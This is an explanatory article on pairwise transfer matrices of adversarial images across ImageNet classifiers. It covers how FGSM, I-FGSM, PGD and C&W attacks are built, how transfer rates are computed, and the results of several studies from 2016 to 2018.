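# Pairwise transfer matrices across large sets of ImageNet classifiers

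## What a transfer matrix is and how to read one

A transfer matrix is a table of how often adversarial images made on one image classifier also fool another. An adversarial image is a photograph with a small, deliberate change to its pixels that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Attackers compute the change from the inner workings of one network, but the image often fools other networks too, including ones the attacker has no access to. To measure this, researchers make adversarial images on each network in a trained set, test them on all the others and record the results in the table.

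The networks in these studies are classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The subset that researchers use most has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Its clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images, usually from a validation set of 50,000, that it classifies correctly.

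Training such a network takes a lot of computing, so people who study transfer mostly download trained ones from a model zoo, a public library such as torchvision or PyTorch Image Models (timm). *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses 69 networks, all from timm. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) uses 48, of which 47 are from timm.

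### How the adversarial images are made

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used simple arithmetic to explain why tiny input changes can have large effects. Take a layer that multiplies n inputs by n weights and sums the products. If every input moves by a small amount ε in the direction that raises its product, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A network with a 224×224 colour input has 150,528 input values, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

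Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs one gradient. Let J(x, y) be the network's loss on image x with correct label y, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The gradient of J with respect to the pixels gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the same amount in that direction:

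x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of the pixel range, so with ε = 8/255, a value of 120 on the 0–255 scale can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8.

One step relies on the gradient at the original image, and that gradient goes out of date as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and computed a new gradient at each:

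x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one pixel level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They called this the basic iterative method, but most later papers call it iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM.

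Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, uses the update

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

where Π moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. When the budget limits each pixel separately, that nearest point is the clipped image, so the update is the same as in I-FGSM. In practice the two differ in where they begin: I-FGSM starts at the original image, while Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random points inside the budget. On two small image datasets the loss climbed to much the same level from every start, which they took as a sign that PGD is about as strong as an attack based on gradients can be. That is a statement about attacks on the network that supplies the gradients. It does not follow that PGD images transfer best.

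### Sources, targets and cells

The source model supplies the gradients used to make the adversarial images, and the target model is the network they are tested on. Usually each row is a source and each column is a target. Each cell gives the transfer rate (some papers call it the fooling rate), which is the share of the source's adversarial images that the target misclassifies. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) instead reports the target's accuracy on those images, so a low number means strong transfer. Its 19% for images made on ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16 is a transfer rate of 81%.

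The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same network, record white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the target. An iterated white-box attack on an ordinary network succeeds nearly 100% of the time, and averages normally exclude these cells. A set of n networks gives n(n−1) ordered pairs, which is 306 for the 18 networks that Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* and 4,692 for a set of 69. The pairs are ordered because ResNet to VGG and VGG to ResNet are separate measurements. The attack has to run only once per source, since every target can classify the same batch of images. Because the cells in a row share those images, they are not independent observations.

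The attacks described so far are untargeted, so they succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a specific wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. The attacker takes steps that lower the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

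Targeted attacks transfer far less well than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues made both kinds of adversarial image on five networks, with perturbations of about the same size. Off the diagonal, the untargeted images fooled the target network in 61% to 95% of cases, but the targeted images were given the chosen label in only 0% to 4%. A transfer matrix for a simple targeted attack therefore has high values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. "Transfer rate" on its own means the untargeted rate.

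### A small matrix, worked through

This example uses four invented networks from two architecture families, which are groups of networks that share a design but differ in depth or width. A1 and A2 form one family, and B1 and B2 form the other. Each cell shows a transfer rate in per cent.

| Source ↓ / Target → | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 66 | 36 | 48 | 50 |
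| A2 | 54 | – | 24 | 36 | 38 |
| B1 | 24 | 24 | – | 66 | 38 |
| B2 | 24 | 24 | 54 | – | 34 |
| Column mean | 34 | 38 | 38 | 50 | 40 |

A good source shows up as a row of high numbers. Images made on A1 fool B1 and B2 36% and 48% of the time, in each case 12 points more than images made on A2. An easy target, such as B2 here, shows up as a column of high numbers. Families show up as blocks of high numbers around the diagonal if the table lists related models next to each other. The four cells that pair two models from the same family hold 54 or 66, and no other cell exceeds 48.

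To separate the three patterns, subtract from each cell its row mean and its column mean, and add back the overall mean of 40 (otherwise it comes off twice). For A1 to B2 this gives 48 − 50 − 50 + 40 = −12. The raw cell looks fairly high, but a good source against an easy target should have reached 60, so transfer between these two is weaker than their averages predict. The full set of remainders is:

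| Source ↓ / Target → | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | +18 | −12 | −12 |
| A2 | +22 | – | −12 | −12 |
| B1 | −8 | −12 | – | +18 |
| B2 | −4 | −8 | +22 | – |

Only the family pattern is left, positive within families and negative between them. The method makes this pattern slightly uneven. Each invented cell is 24 points, plus 30 if the two networks are related, 12 if the source is A1, and 12 if the target is B2. A2, B1 and B2 are therefore equally good sources, but B2's row mean is 34 and the other two have row means of 38, because B2 is the easiest target and only its own row excludes it. Fitting all source and target effects together by least squares, using only the off-diagonal cells, removes the distortion and gives exactly +20 within families and −10 between them. With n networks, the error in a row mean is the network's own effect as a target divided by n−1, so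 it matters with four networks and very little with 69.

The choice of networks is a bigger problem, and it does not shrink in the same way. Suppose the set held three A networks and one B. Under the same rule, each A network would be paired with a relative in two of the three off-diagonal cells in its row, and in two of the three in its column. This would add 20 points to each mean, while B would gain nothing. A network can therefore look like a good source or an easy target only because the set includes its relatives.

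A table in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) shows the same effects. It covers six torchvision networks from three families, attacked with five steps of I-FGSM at a budget of 15/255. The VGG networks include batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signal between stages. The means are calculated here from the table's cells.

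| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 49.2 | 35.8 | 47.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2 | – | 41.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 45.8 |
| VGG-13 | 26.8 | 10.8 | – | 90.7 | 15.9 | 11.7 | 31.2 |
| VGG-16 | 26.1 | 11.1 | 91.1 | – | 16.8 | 13.2 | 31.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 57.8 | – | 73.6 | 60.9 |
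| DenseNet-161 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 | – | 60.3 |
| Column mean | 46.0 | 34.1 | 61.1 | 59.2 | 41.5 | 35.5 | 46.2 |

The DenseNets are the best sources. The VGG networks have row means of about 31%, which describe none of their cells, because adversarial images made on one VGG fool the other about 91% of the time and networks outside the family about 16% of the time. The VGG networks have the highest column means as targets, even when the cell for the other VGG is left out.

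Transfer between families can also be very lopsided. Images made on DenseNet-121 fool VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while images made on VGG-13 fool DenseNet-121 15.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues' text gives 19.1% for the second direction, but their table lists that figure under one-step FGSM. They concluded that similarity between two networks cannot account for transfer on its own, because it is the same in both directions.

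Real matrices also have exceptions to the block pattern. Maho and colleagues ordered their 48 networks by family and found the expected blocks along the diagonal, but ConViT, a vision transformer, transferred very well to Twins, which has a different architecture. EfficientNet-B0 transferred better to the large MixNet than the medium MixNet did. One small PiT transformer was a good source against every target, and DPN-68b was a poor source against all of them.

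Their cells hold a score instead of a transfer rate. The score is 1 if the transferred image needs no more distortion than a white-box attack on the target, 0 if it does no better than an attack that only queries the target for labels, and negative if it does worse. They objected that success rates can overstate how well attacks from a robust source transfer, because fooling a robust network takes a large perturbation, and a large perturbation will fool any weaker network whatever its direction. Giving every source the same ε removes much of this problem but not all of it, because an iterated attack may not use its whole budget.

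### Which images to count

A transfer rate is a fraction, and papers disagree about the denominator. Three versions are in use:

- **All images.** Every test image counts, and the target fails whenever its answer on the attacked image is wrong.
- **Images the source classifies correctly.** Su and colleagues built their main matrices this way. They dropped the images that the source already got wrong, and kept those on which the attack failed to fool the source.
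- **Images both classify correctly.** Hwang and colleagues write this set as X_AB for networks A and B. The rate from A to B is then the number of images in X_AB whose attacked version B misclassifies, divided by the size of X_AB.

The choice matters because classifiers make mistakes without any attack. In Su and colleagues' set, the smallest network, MobileNet-0.25, has a clean accuracy of 41.5%, and the most accurate, NASNet, has 82.7%. If all images count, a perturbation that does nothing has a "transfer rate" of 58.5% on MobileNet-0.25 and 17.3% on NASNet. A reader would conclude that NASNet is much harder to attack, although the 41-point gap is only the difference in clean accuracy.

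The problem remains with a real attack. Suppose the attack fools each network on 30% of the images the network would otherwise get right, and corrects none of the network's mistakes. Calculated over all images, the rates are 71% for MobileNet and 42% for NASNet.

Keeping only the images that the source classifies correctly helps in one direction and hardly at all in the other. Out of 1,000 images, NASNet classifies 827 correctly and MobileNet 415. With NASNet as the source, MobileNet can be right on at most 415 of the 827 remaining images, so the useless perturbation still scores at least 412/827, or about 50%. With MobileNet as the source, the score could be anywhere from 0% to 42%, depending on how much the two networks' mistakes overlap.

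The models' errors probably overlap a good deal. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 deliberately different networks and found that nearly all of them got the same 46.0% of the ImageNet validation images right and the same 11.5% wrong. Both scores should therefore lie towards the lower end of their ranges. Clean errors still set a high minimum for a weak target, but a low one for an accurate target attacked from a weak source.

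When only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack are counted, a useless perturbation scores 0% in every cell. This version is better for judging whether accurate networks are easier or harder targets. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) applies the same reasoning outside the ImageNet zoo, counting only images that the target classified correctly before the attack to separate existing errors from those the attack causes.

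Many studies go further and use one fixed set of images that every network in the matrix classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues and Maho and colleagues each used 100 such images, and Wu and colleagues drew 5,000 for each experiment. A common set makes all cells comparable, but a single weak network shrinks the set for all of them. When Su and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on images that all 18 networks got right, 327 of 1,000 were left. The remaining images are also easier than typical ImageNet images, and transfer may well be weaker on them. With only 100 images, a cell near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

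Some papers narrow the denominator further and count only images that fooled the source. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines the fooling rate this way. If an attack fools the source on 60 of 100 images and the target on 30 of those 60, the rate is 50%, whereas counting all 100 would give 30% or slightly more. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) adopts the narrower count because it isolates transfer from the strength of the attack. For an iterated attack on undefended networks, the two rates are close because nearly every image fools its source.

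Other experimental choices also change the values in the matrix. Su and colleagues found that transfer rises with ε and, for I-FGSM, falls as the number of steps grows. Wu and colleagues instead found that five steps transferred better than one for most pairs, though not from VGG models to other families. Because networks take inputs of different sizes, adversarial images may also need to be adapted to the target. Su and colleagues cropped or padded them, since resizing weakened the attack considerably, while Hwang and colleagues resized them. There are no standard settings yet. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) uses 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) recommends an ε of 4/255 for untargeted tests and 16/255 for targeted ones.

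## The first ImageNet transfer tables, 2016 and 2017

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that adversarial images made on one network often fool others. Their transfer tables covered only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes. In October and November 2016 several groups published tables for ImageNet networks. Two of these tables cover different architecture families and use attacks computed separately for each image, but their transfer rates differ widely. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, reported rates of 8% to 29% between closely related networks. Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2017) found 61% to 95% between any two networks. Most of the gap comes from the size of the perturbations. The choice of networks does not explain it, because all five of Liu's are also among Rozsa's eight.

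### Eight networks and the smallest perturbation that works

Rozsa and colleagues used eight public networks from four families. On clean images, AlexNet had an accuracy of 56.8%, VGG-16 68.4% and VGG-19 68.5%. Two GoogLeNets, which groups at Berkeley and Princeton had trained separately, reached 68.9% and 67.1%. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 reached 72.9%, 74.3% and 74.9%. AlexNet expects slightly larger images than the others, so the team retrained it for one pass through the data at the common size of 224×224 pixels.

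The attacks used 10,000 training images, 10 from each of the 1,000 classes, chosen because all eight networks classified them correctly. The networks had already learned from these images, so they may have resisted attacks on them more than attacks on new photographs.

They made adversarial images in three ways:

- **Fast gradient sign (FGS)** is another name for FGSM.
- **Fast gradient value (FGV)** follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, so pixels with a larger gradient move further.
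- **Hot/cold (HC1)** lowers the score of the correct ("cold") class and at the same time raises the score of another ("hot") class, here the one the network rated most similar. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, had introduced the method earlier that year.

In each case they used the smallest step in the chosen direction that changed the source model's prediction, so there was no common budget ε. Every image fooled its own source by construction, and sources that were harder to fool produced images with larger perturbations.

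They also used the size of that smallest step to measure robustness. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the largest pixel change needed in an FGV image was 1 level (out of 255) on VGG-16, 3 on the Berkeley GoogLeNet, 5 on ResNet-50 and 9 on ResNet-152. Across the 10,000 images, the more accurate networks also generally needed larger perturbations. Rozsa and colleagues concluded that better networks are less vulnerable, and suggested that they learn features which keep the classes further apart. Su and colleagues later argued that networks lose robustness as they gain accuracy. Both claims concern attacks on the network that supplies the gradients, so neither establishes whether accurate networks resist adversarial images made on other networks.

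For transfer, Rozsa and colleagues quoted these FGS rates between related networks:

| Pair | Forward (%) | Reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → VGG-19 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| Berkeley GoogLeNet → Princeton GoogLeNet | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| ResNet-101 → ResNet-50 | 12.1 | 8.0 |

In these tables, adversarial images transfer mainly between networks of similar design. With 10,000 images, the transfer rates have standard errors of less than half a percentage point, so the differences between them are not sampling noise. Knowing that two networks belong to the same family is not enough to predict the rate between them. The two GoogLeNets share a design and differ mainly in training, yet images transfer between them about half as often as between two VGGs of different depth.

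FGV and HC1 images transferred less than FGS images. The highest rate for either was 9.99%, for HC1 images made on ResNet-152, the most accurate network, and tested on AlexNet, the least accurate. Images made on AlexNet almost never fooled any other network.

The ResNets were generally the best sources. Rozsa and colleagues attributed this to perturbation size, since the ResNets were the hardest networks to fool and so needed the largest perturbations. These differences in perturbation size make the rows hard to compare, which is the problem Maho and colleagues raised about success rates. Rozsa and colleagues acknowledged that some perturbations were plainly visible and that these raised the measured rates. They proposed screening images with a perceptual similarity score but did not set a threshold.

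They judged the security threat from transfer to be "moderate, at most", partly because practical systems often combine several networks and because few images transferred between the ResNets they tested.

### Five networks and a large, roughly equal distortion

Liu and colleagues used ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with clean accuracies from 68.3% to 74.6%, and 100 validation images. They measured distortion as the root mean square deviation (RMSD) between the adversarial image x* and the original x:

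RMSD = √( Σᵢ (x*ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N )

Here N is the number of pixel values, each on the 0–255 scale. The RMSD of an FGSM image equals its ε, apart from the effect of clipping pixel values at 0 or 255. The main experiments used an RMSD of about 23, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 23/255, nearly three times the common 8/255.

Their main attack ran 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimisation method, to lower the probability that the source gave to the correct class. They controlled distortion through the step size, with no penalty for distance from the original, and this kept the RMSD nearly equal across sources (22.5 to 23.8). The table below restates their results as transfer rates and adds row and column means. Its last line gives the error rate after they added random Gaussian noise of about the same RMSD to the same images.

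| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 | 84.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | – | 79 | 79 | 88 | 81.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | – | 79 | 82 | 79.5 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | – | 95 | 84.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | – | 67.5 |
| Column mean | 74.3 | 78.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 79.7 |
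| Random noise | 17 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 33 | |

Every cell is far above the noise line, so the transfer is real. GoogLeNet is the easiest target, but it also makes the most mistakes under random noise, so some of the difference between targets has nothing to do with adversarial direction.

The blocks that Rozsa and colleagues saw are missing here. Liu and colleagues pointed out that images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 more often than images made on the other two ResNets did. The margin is small (83 images against 82 and 79), but on average, too, images made on one ResNet fooled another ResNet less often (81%) than they fooled the two unrelated networks (83%).

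Liu and colleagues also ran the attack with a much smaller step, which gave an RMSD between 1.2 and 1.6. The images still fooled their source model every time, but the average transfer rate fell to 8%. At this size the family pattern appears, with the rate averaging 11.5% between two ResNets and 5.3% between a ResNet and either of the other networks. These averages rest on a few images per cell, but they are close to what Rozsa and colleagues found with minimal perturbations. Large perturbations bring most transfer rates near the maximum, which hides the differences between families.

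Rozsa and colleagues found that sign-based images transferred better than images that follow the raw gradient, and thought this was because the sign also changes pixels that hardly matter to the source. When Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds at nearly the same RMSD, the raw-gradient images transferred better, at an average rate of 82.5% against 73.5%. The sign version's advantage in the earlier study probably came from larger total changes.

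Liu and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between different networks' gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages ran from 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular, but a rough calculation suggests that even this small overlap could be enough for transfer. An image with an RMSD of 23 has moved a distance of about 8,900 (23 times the square root of 150,528, the number of pixel values). With a cosine of 0.03, about 270 of that distance lies along the target's own gradient. In the tiger shark example, Rozsa and colleagues needed a distance of 166 to fool ResNet-152 and 16 to fool VGG-16. This compares one photograph with an average, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

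### Transfer of a chosen label

Liu and colleagues also built the first targeted transfer table for ImageNet. For each image, they picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the correct one, then counted how often another network gave exactly that label. The last line of the table gives the results for images made on four networks at once and tested on the fifth.

| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
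|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet-101 | 3 | 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| The other four together | 38 | 43 | 46 | 24 | 11 |

With a single source model, the success rates in the off-diagonal cells average 1.6%. Raising the RMSD to about 31 left all of them at 5% or below. Counting an attack as successful whenever the chosen label was among the target model's top five classes raised the best cell to only 11%.

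One-step attacks did even worse, because they rarely produced the chosen label on the source network. Such an attack can only move the image along one line. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels around one photograph on a plane containing VGG-16's gradient direction. No network assigned more than 21 different labels across the plane, so no step size could reach the other 979 or more classes there.

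However, untargeted images carry some information about the label. Among images made on VGG-16 that fooled both networks in a pair, the two networks gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong labels. The three pairs of ResNets agreed most often (29% to 40%), and no other pair exceeded 23%. Belonging to the same family therefore still affects which mistakes the networks make at this distortion, though it no longer affects how often they make them.

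The images made on four networks at once came from an ensemble attack, which raises the average probability the networks give to the chosen label. These images had an RMSD of about 30, but distortion alone cannot explain the gain, since images made on a single network with about the same distortion had failed. The untargeted version of the attack fooled the left-out network on 94% to 100% of images with an RMSD of about 17. This weakens the case for ensembles as a defence, because an image that fools several networks is likely to fool one more.

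Liu and colleagues then submitted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose networks they knew nothing about. By their own judgment, 18% of the targeted images made using four networks received a label close to the chosen one, compared with 2% of those made using VGG-16 alone. This is a much more serious threat than Rozsa and colleagues described, but it depends on larger perturbations. Rozsa and colleagues had argued that images with visible changes should not count as adversarial.

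### What five to eight networks can establish

These tables are enough to show that adversarial examples can transfer between ImageNet networks, since that takes only a few cells well above the noise level. They also show that a simple attack on one network rarely makes another predict the attacker's chosen label. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) found the same with 1,000 images made on Inception V3 and tested on four other networks, with most of the targeted attacks transferring less than 0.5% of the time.

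That rarity depended on the attack. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trained a separate network to generate the perturbations and reached a 47% targeted success rate from a VGG-19 to ResNet-50. The near-empty tables of 2016 reflect the limits of the methods of the time rather than a property of the networks.

Five networks are too few to reveal a trend with accuracy or size. In Liu's table the three ResNets are the most accurate networks and also the hardest targets, but the five networks represent only three designs. Three designs can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect match between accuracy and difficulty as a target would occur by chance one time in six. The match is not perfect either. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet differ by 0.4 points in clean accuracy and by 8.5 points as targets. Among the ResNets, the column means differ by less than 4 points, while a single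 cell near 80% has a standard error of 4 points.

Rozsa's set of eight networks has the same weakness. The networks fall into three groups by accuracy: AlexNet at 57%, the VGGs and GoogLeNets at 67% to 69%, and the ResNets at 73% to 75%. The groups also differ in depth and in when they were designed, and only the ResNets have skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it to a later one. Any of these differences could explain why the ResNets were harder to fool.

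*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested the effect of network size separately from design by multiplying the number of filters in each layer of Inception v3 by factors from 0.5 to 2. Without adversarial training (training on adversarial images so that the network resists them), robustness to white-box attacks peaked at an intermediate width. The paper's transfer table covers only four Inception networks and has no comparable series of widths.

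The ranking of sources also changes from one table to the next. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single perturbation for each network that fools it on most photographs, then tested each perturbation on five other networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources, with average fooling rates of 62% and 61%, and ResNet-152 came fifth of six with 47%. In Liu's table, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 tie for first, and in the table by Wu and colleagues, the VGGs are the worst sources. These studies used different attacks, perturbation sizes and sets of networks, so none of their rankings can be taken as general.

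Later matrices enlarged Liu's design in both directions, to thousands of images and as many as 69 networks.

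## Eighteen convolutional networks and 306 pairs

Su and colleagues extended the pairwise design from a few networks to 18 and presented the results at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2018. By their account, their study of 306 ordered pairs was the largest such comparison up to then. They ran two experiments on the same networks. One, a white-box experiment, measured how small a change fools each network when the attacker has that network's own gradients. It led to the paper's main claim, that more accurate networks are less robust. The other measured transfer between every pair. Because the claim about accuracy rests entirely on the white-box experiment, it does not establish which networks are easy transfer targets.

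### The networks

All 18 are convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across the image. They date from 2012 to 2017 and belong to seven families. Inception-v1 is another name for GoogLeNet.

| Family | Networks | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Input width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | AlexNet | 60 | 56.9 | 227 |
| VGG | 16, 19 | 138, 144 | 71.5, 71.1 | 224 |
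| Inception | v1, v2 | 6.7, 11.3 | 69.8, 73.9 | 224 |
| Inception | v3, v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 23.9, 42.9, 56.1 | 78.0, 80.2, 80.4 | 299 |
| ResNet-v2 | 50, 101, 152 | 25.7, 44.8, 60.6 | 75.6, 77.0, 77.8 | 299 |
| DenseNet | 121, 169, 161 | 8.2, 14.4, 29.0 | 74.9, 76.1, 77.6 | 224 |
| MobileNet | 0.25, 0.50, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.4, 4.3 | 41.5, 59.1, 70.9 | 224 |
| NASNet | NASNet | 88.9 | 82.7 | 331 |

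The accuracies are published figures, mostly from the documentation of the TensorFlow-Slim model zoo. The input widths come from the team's released code, *Adversarial Survey*, which feeds images 224 pixels wide to all three MobileNets. The full names of the two smaller ones, MobileNet-0.25-128 and MobileNet-0.50-160, indicate versions for 128 and 160 pixels, so their accuracy in the experiment may differ from the published 41.5% and 59.1%.

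The set covers a much wider range of accuracy than the 2016 tables, and in five families it varies depth or width while the basic design stays similar. It has few networks at either end of the accuracy range, and AlexNet and NASNet are each the only member of their family. The only networks below 60% accuracy are AlexNet and two MobileNets, so any finding about "weak" networks rests on those two designs.

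### Four attacks

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the ImageNet validation set. For each network, they dropped the images it misclassified and attacked the rest three times, aiming for any wrong label, a random label, and the label the network rated least likely. If the published accuracies hold for this sample, between about 415 images (MobileNet-0.25) and 827 (NASNet) remain for each source network. A transfer rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to ignore when comparing cells that differ widely.

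FGSM and I-FGSM work within a budget ε, and I-FGSM takes T steps of size ε/T. The paper describes both as following the gradient of the training loss, but the released I-FGSM script always uses the logit of the class instead, the raw score a network computes before it converts scores into probabilities. Rebuilding the experiment from the paper's formula will therefore produce a slightly different attack.

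The other two attacks have no budget and look for the smallest change that works. C&W, which takes its name from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the image x that minimises

λ · f(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

where x₀ is the original image and t is the label the attacker wants. The second term is the squared distance between the two images. The first term measures how far the attack is from success, using the logits Z:

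f(x, t) = max{ maxᵢ≠ₜ (Zᵢ − Zₜ), −κ }

While another class outranks t, f is positive, and lowering it moves t up the ranking. Once t leads, f is negative, and it stops falling when the lead reaches κ. Setting κ = 0 therefore gives an image that is only just classified as t, while a larger κ requires a wider lead and more distortion. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the attack tries several values to find the one that gives the least distortion. An untargeted attack aims for any other class to lead the correct one by κ.

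EAD-L1 (elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks) adds a third term, β‖x − x₀‖₁, where ‖x − x₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. This favours images in which fewer pixel values change. In the released code, β is 0.001 by default, and the attack keeps the successful image with the smallest sum.

As targeted white-box attacks, C&W and EAD-L1 with κ = 0 succeeded almost 100% of the time on almost all the networks. I-FGSM did very well with only 10 steps. One-step FGSM reached the target label less than 3% of the time, and a larger ε lowered its success rate further.

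A fixed κ was a poor basis for comparing networks. At κ = 40 the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50, which is one of the easiest networks to fool by the other measures. Networks produce logits on different scales, so a logit lead of 40 can be modest for one network and unreachable for another. This also affects the transfer results, because Su and colleagues count failed attacks in the denominator of the transfer rate. The released code returns no usable image when EAD-L1 fails, so a network with small logits can look like a poor source at high κ simply because the attack rarely produced an image.

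### How they filled the matrices

The heatmaps put sources in rows, as is usual, but some later papers use a different layout. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, puts sources on the horizontal axis and plots the target's accuracy, so a high number means weak transfer.

For targeted attacks, Su and colleagues counted a success whenever the chosen label appeared among the target model's top five predictions, a looser criterion than requiring it to rank first.

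The team cropped the centre of the image when the source used larger images than the target, and added a white border when it used smaller ones. Based on the sizes in the released code, 186 of the 306 pairs needed cropping or a border. Cropping from 299 pixels to 224 keeps 56% of the picture's area, and cropping from NASNet's 331 to 224 keeps 46%. In the opposite direction, the picture fills the same share of the frame and the rest is white.

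Cropping or padding a photograph can change a network's answer without any attack. Su and colleagues did not report accuracy on clean photographs cropped or padded in the same way, so some of the errors in those 186 cells may not come from the perturbation. The problem is more common in pairs between families, where both networks take the same size of image in 92 of 266 pairs, compared with 28 of the 40 pairs within a family. Cropping or padding could therefore raise or lower rates between families while leaving most rates within families unchanged.

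Some comparisons in the set avoid this. The VGGs, DenseNets, MobileNets and two early Inception networks all take 224-pixel images, while the ResNets and the three later Inception networks take 299-pixel images. Cropping or padding therefore cannot explain differences between families within either group.

### What transferred

Under untargeted I-FGSM with ε = 0.3, adversarial images transferred close to 100% of the time between two DenseNets, two ResNets or two VGGs, regardless of the networks' depths. Rates to other architectures could be much lower. Su and colleagues named only these three families as having near-perfect rates, so the result may not extend to the MobileNets or to the Inception family, whose members differ more in design.

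Near-perfect transfer between networks of different depths was new. Rozsa and colleagues had found 8% to 12% between ResNets of different depths with the smallest perturbation that worked, and Liu and colleagues had found about 81% with a much larger one. The rise fits the differences in perturbation size. The weak transfer between families is harder to reconcile with the earlier work, because images made on one of Liu's five networks usually fooled the unrelated ones as well. One possible reason is that Liu's attack held the total distortion nearly constant, while I-FGSM only caps it, and many I-FGSM images may have stayed far below the cap.

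VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the exception to the family pattern. Images made on them transferred well to all the other networks, so their rows appeared as stripes of high rates across the heatmaps. Su and colleagues found this for every attack, with and without a chosen label, and at reduced ε values of 0.2 and 0.1. They recommended VGG as a starting point for attacks on networks whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

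They suggested that VGG transfers well because it is a plain stack of convolutions, which they described as the stem of all the other networks. They did not test this, and simplicity alone is probably not enough. AlexNet is also a plain stack of convolutions and is older than VGG, yet they did not single it out as a good source. In Rozsa's experiments, which used very small perturbations, images made on AlexNet almost never fooled other networks.

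Input size does not fully explain the stripes either. The DenseNets take images of the same size as the VGGs, so their images went through the same cropping and padding for every target, but they transferred less well than the VGGs' images.

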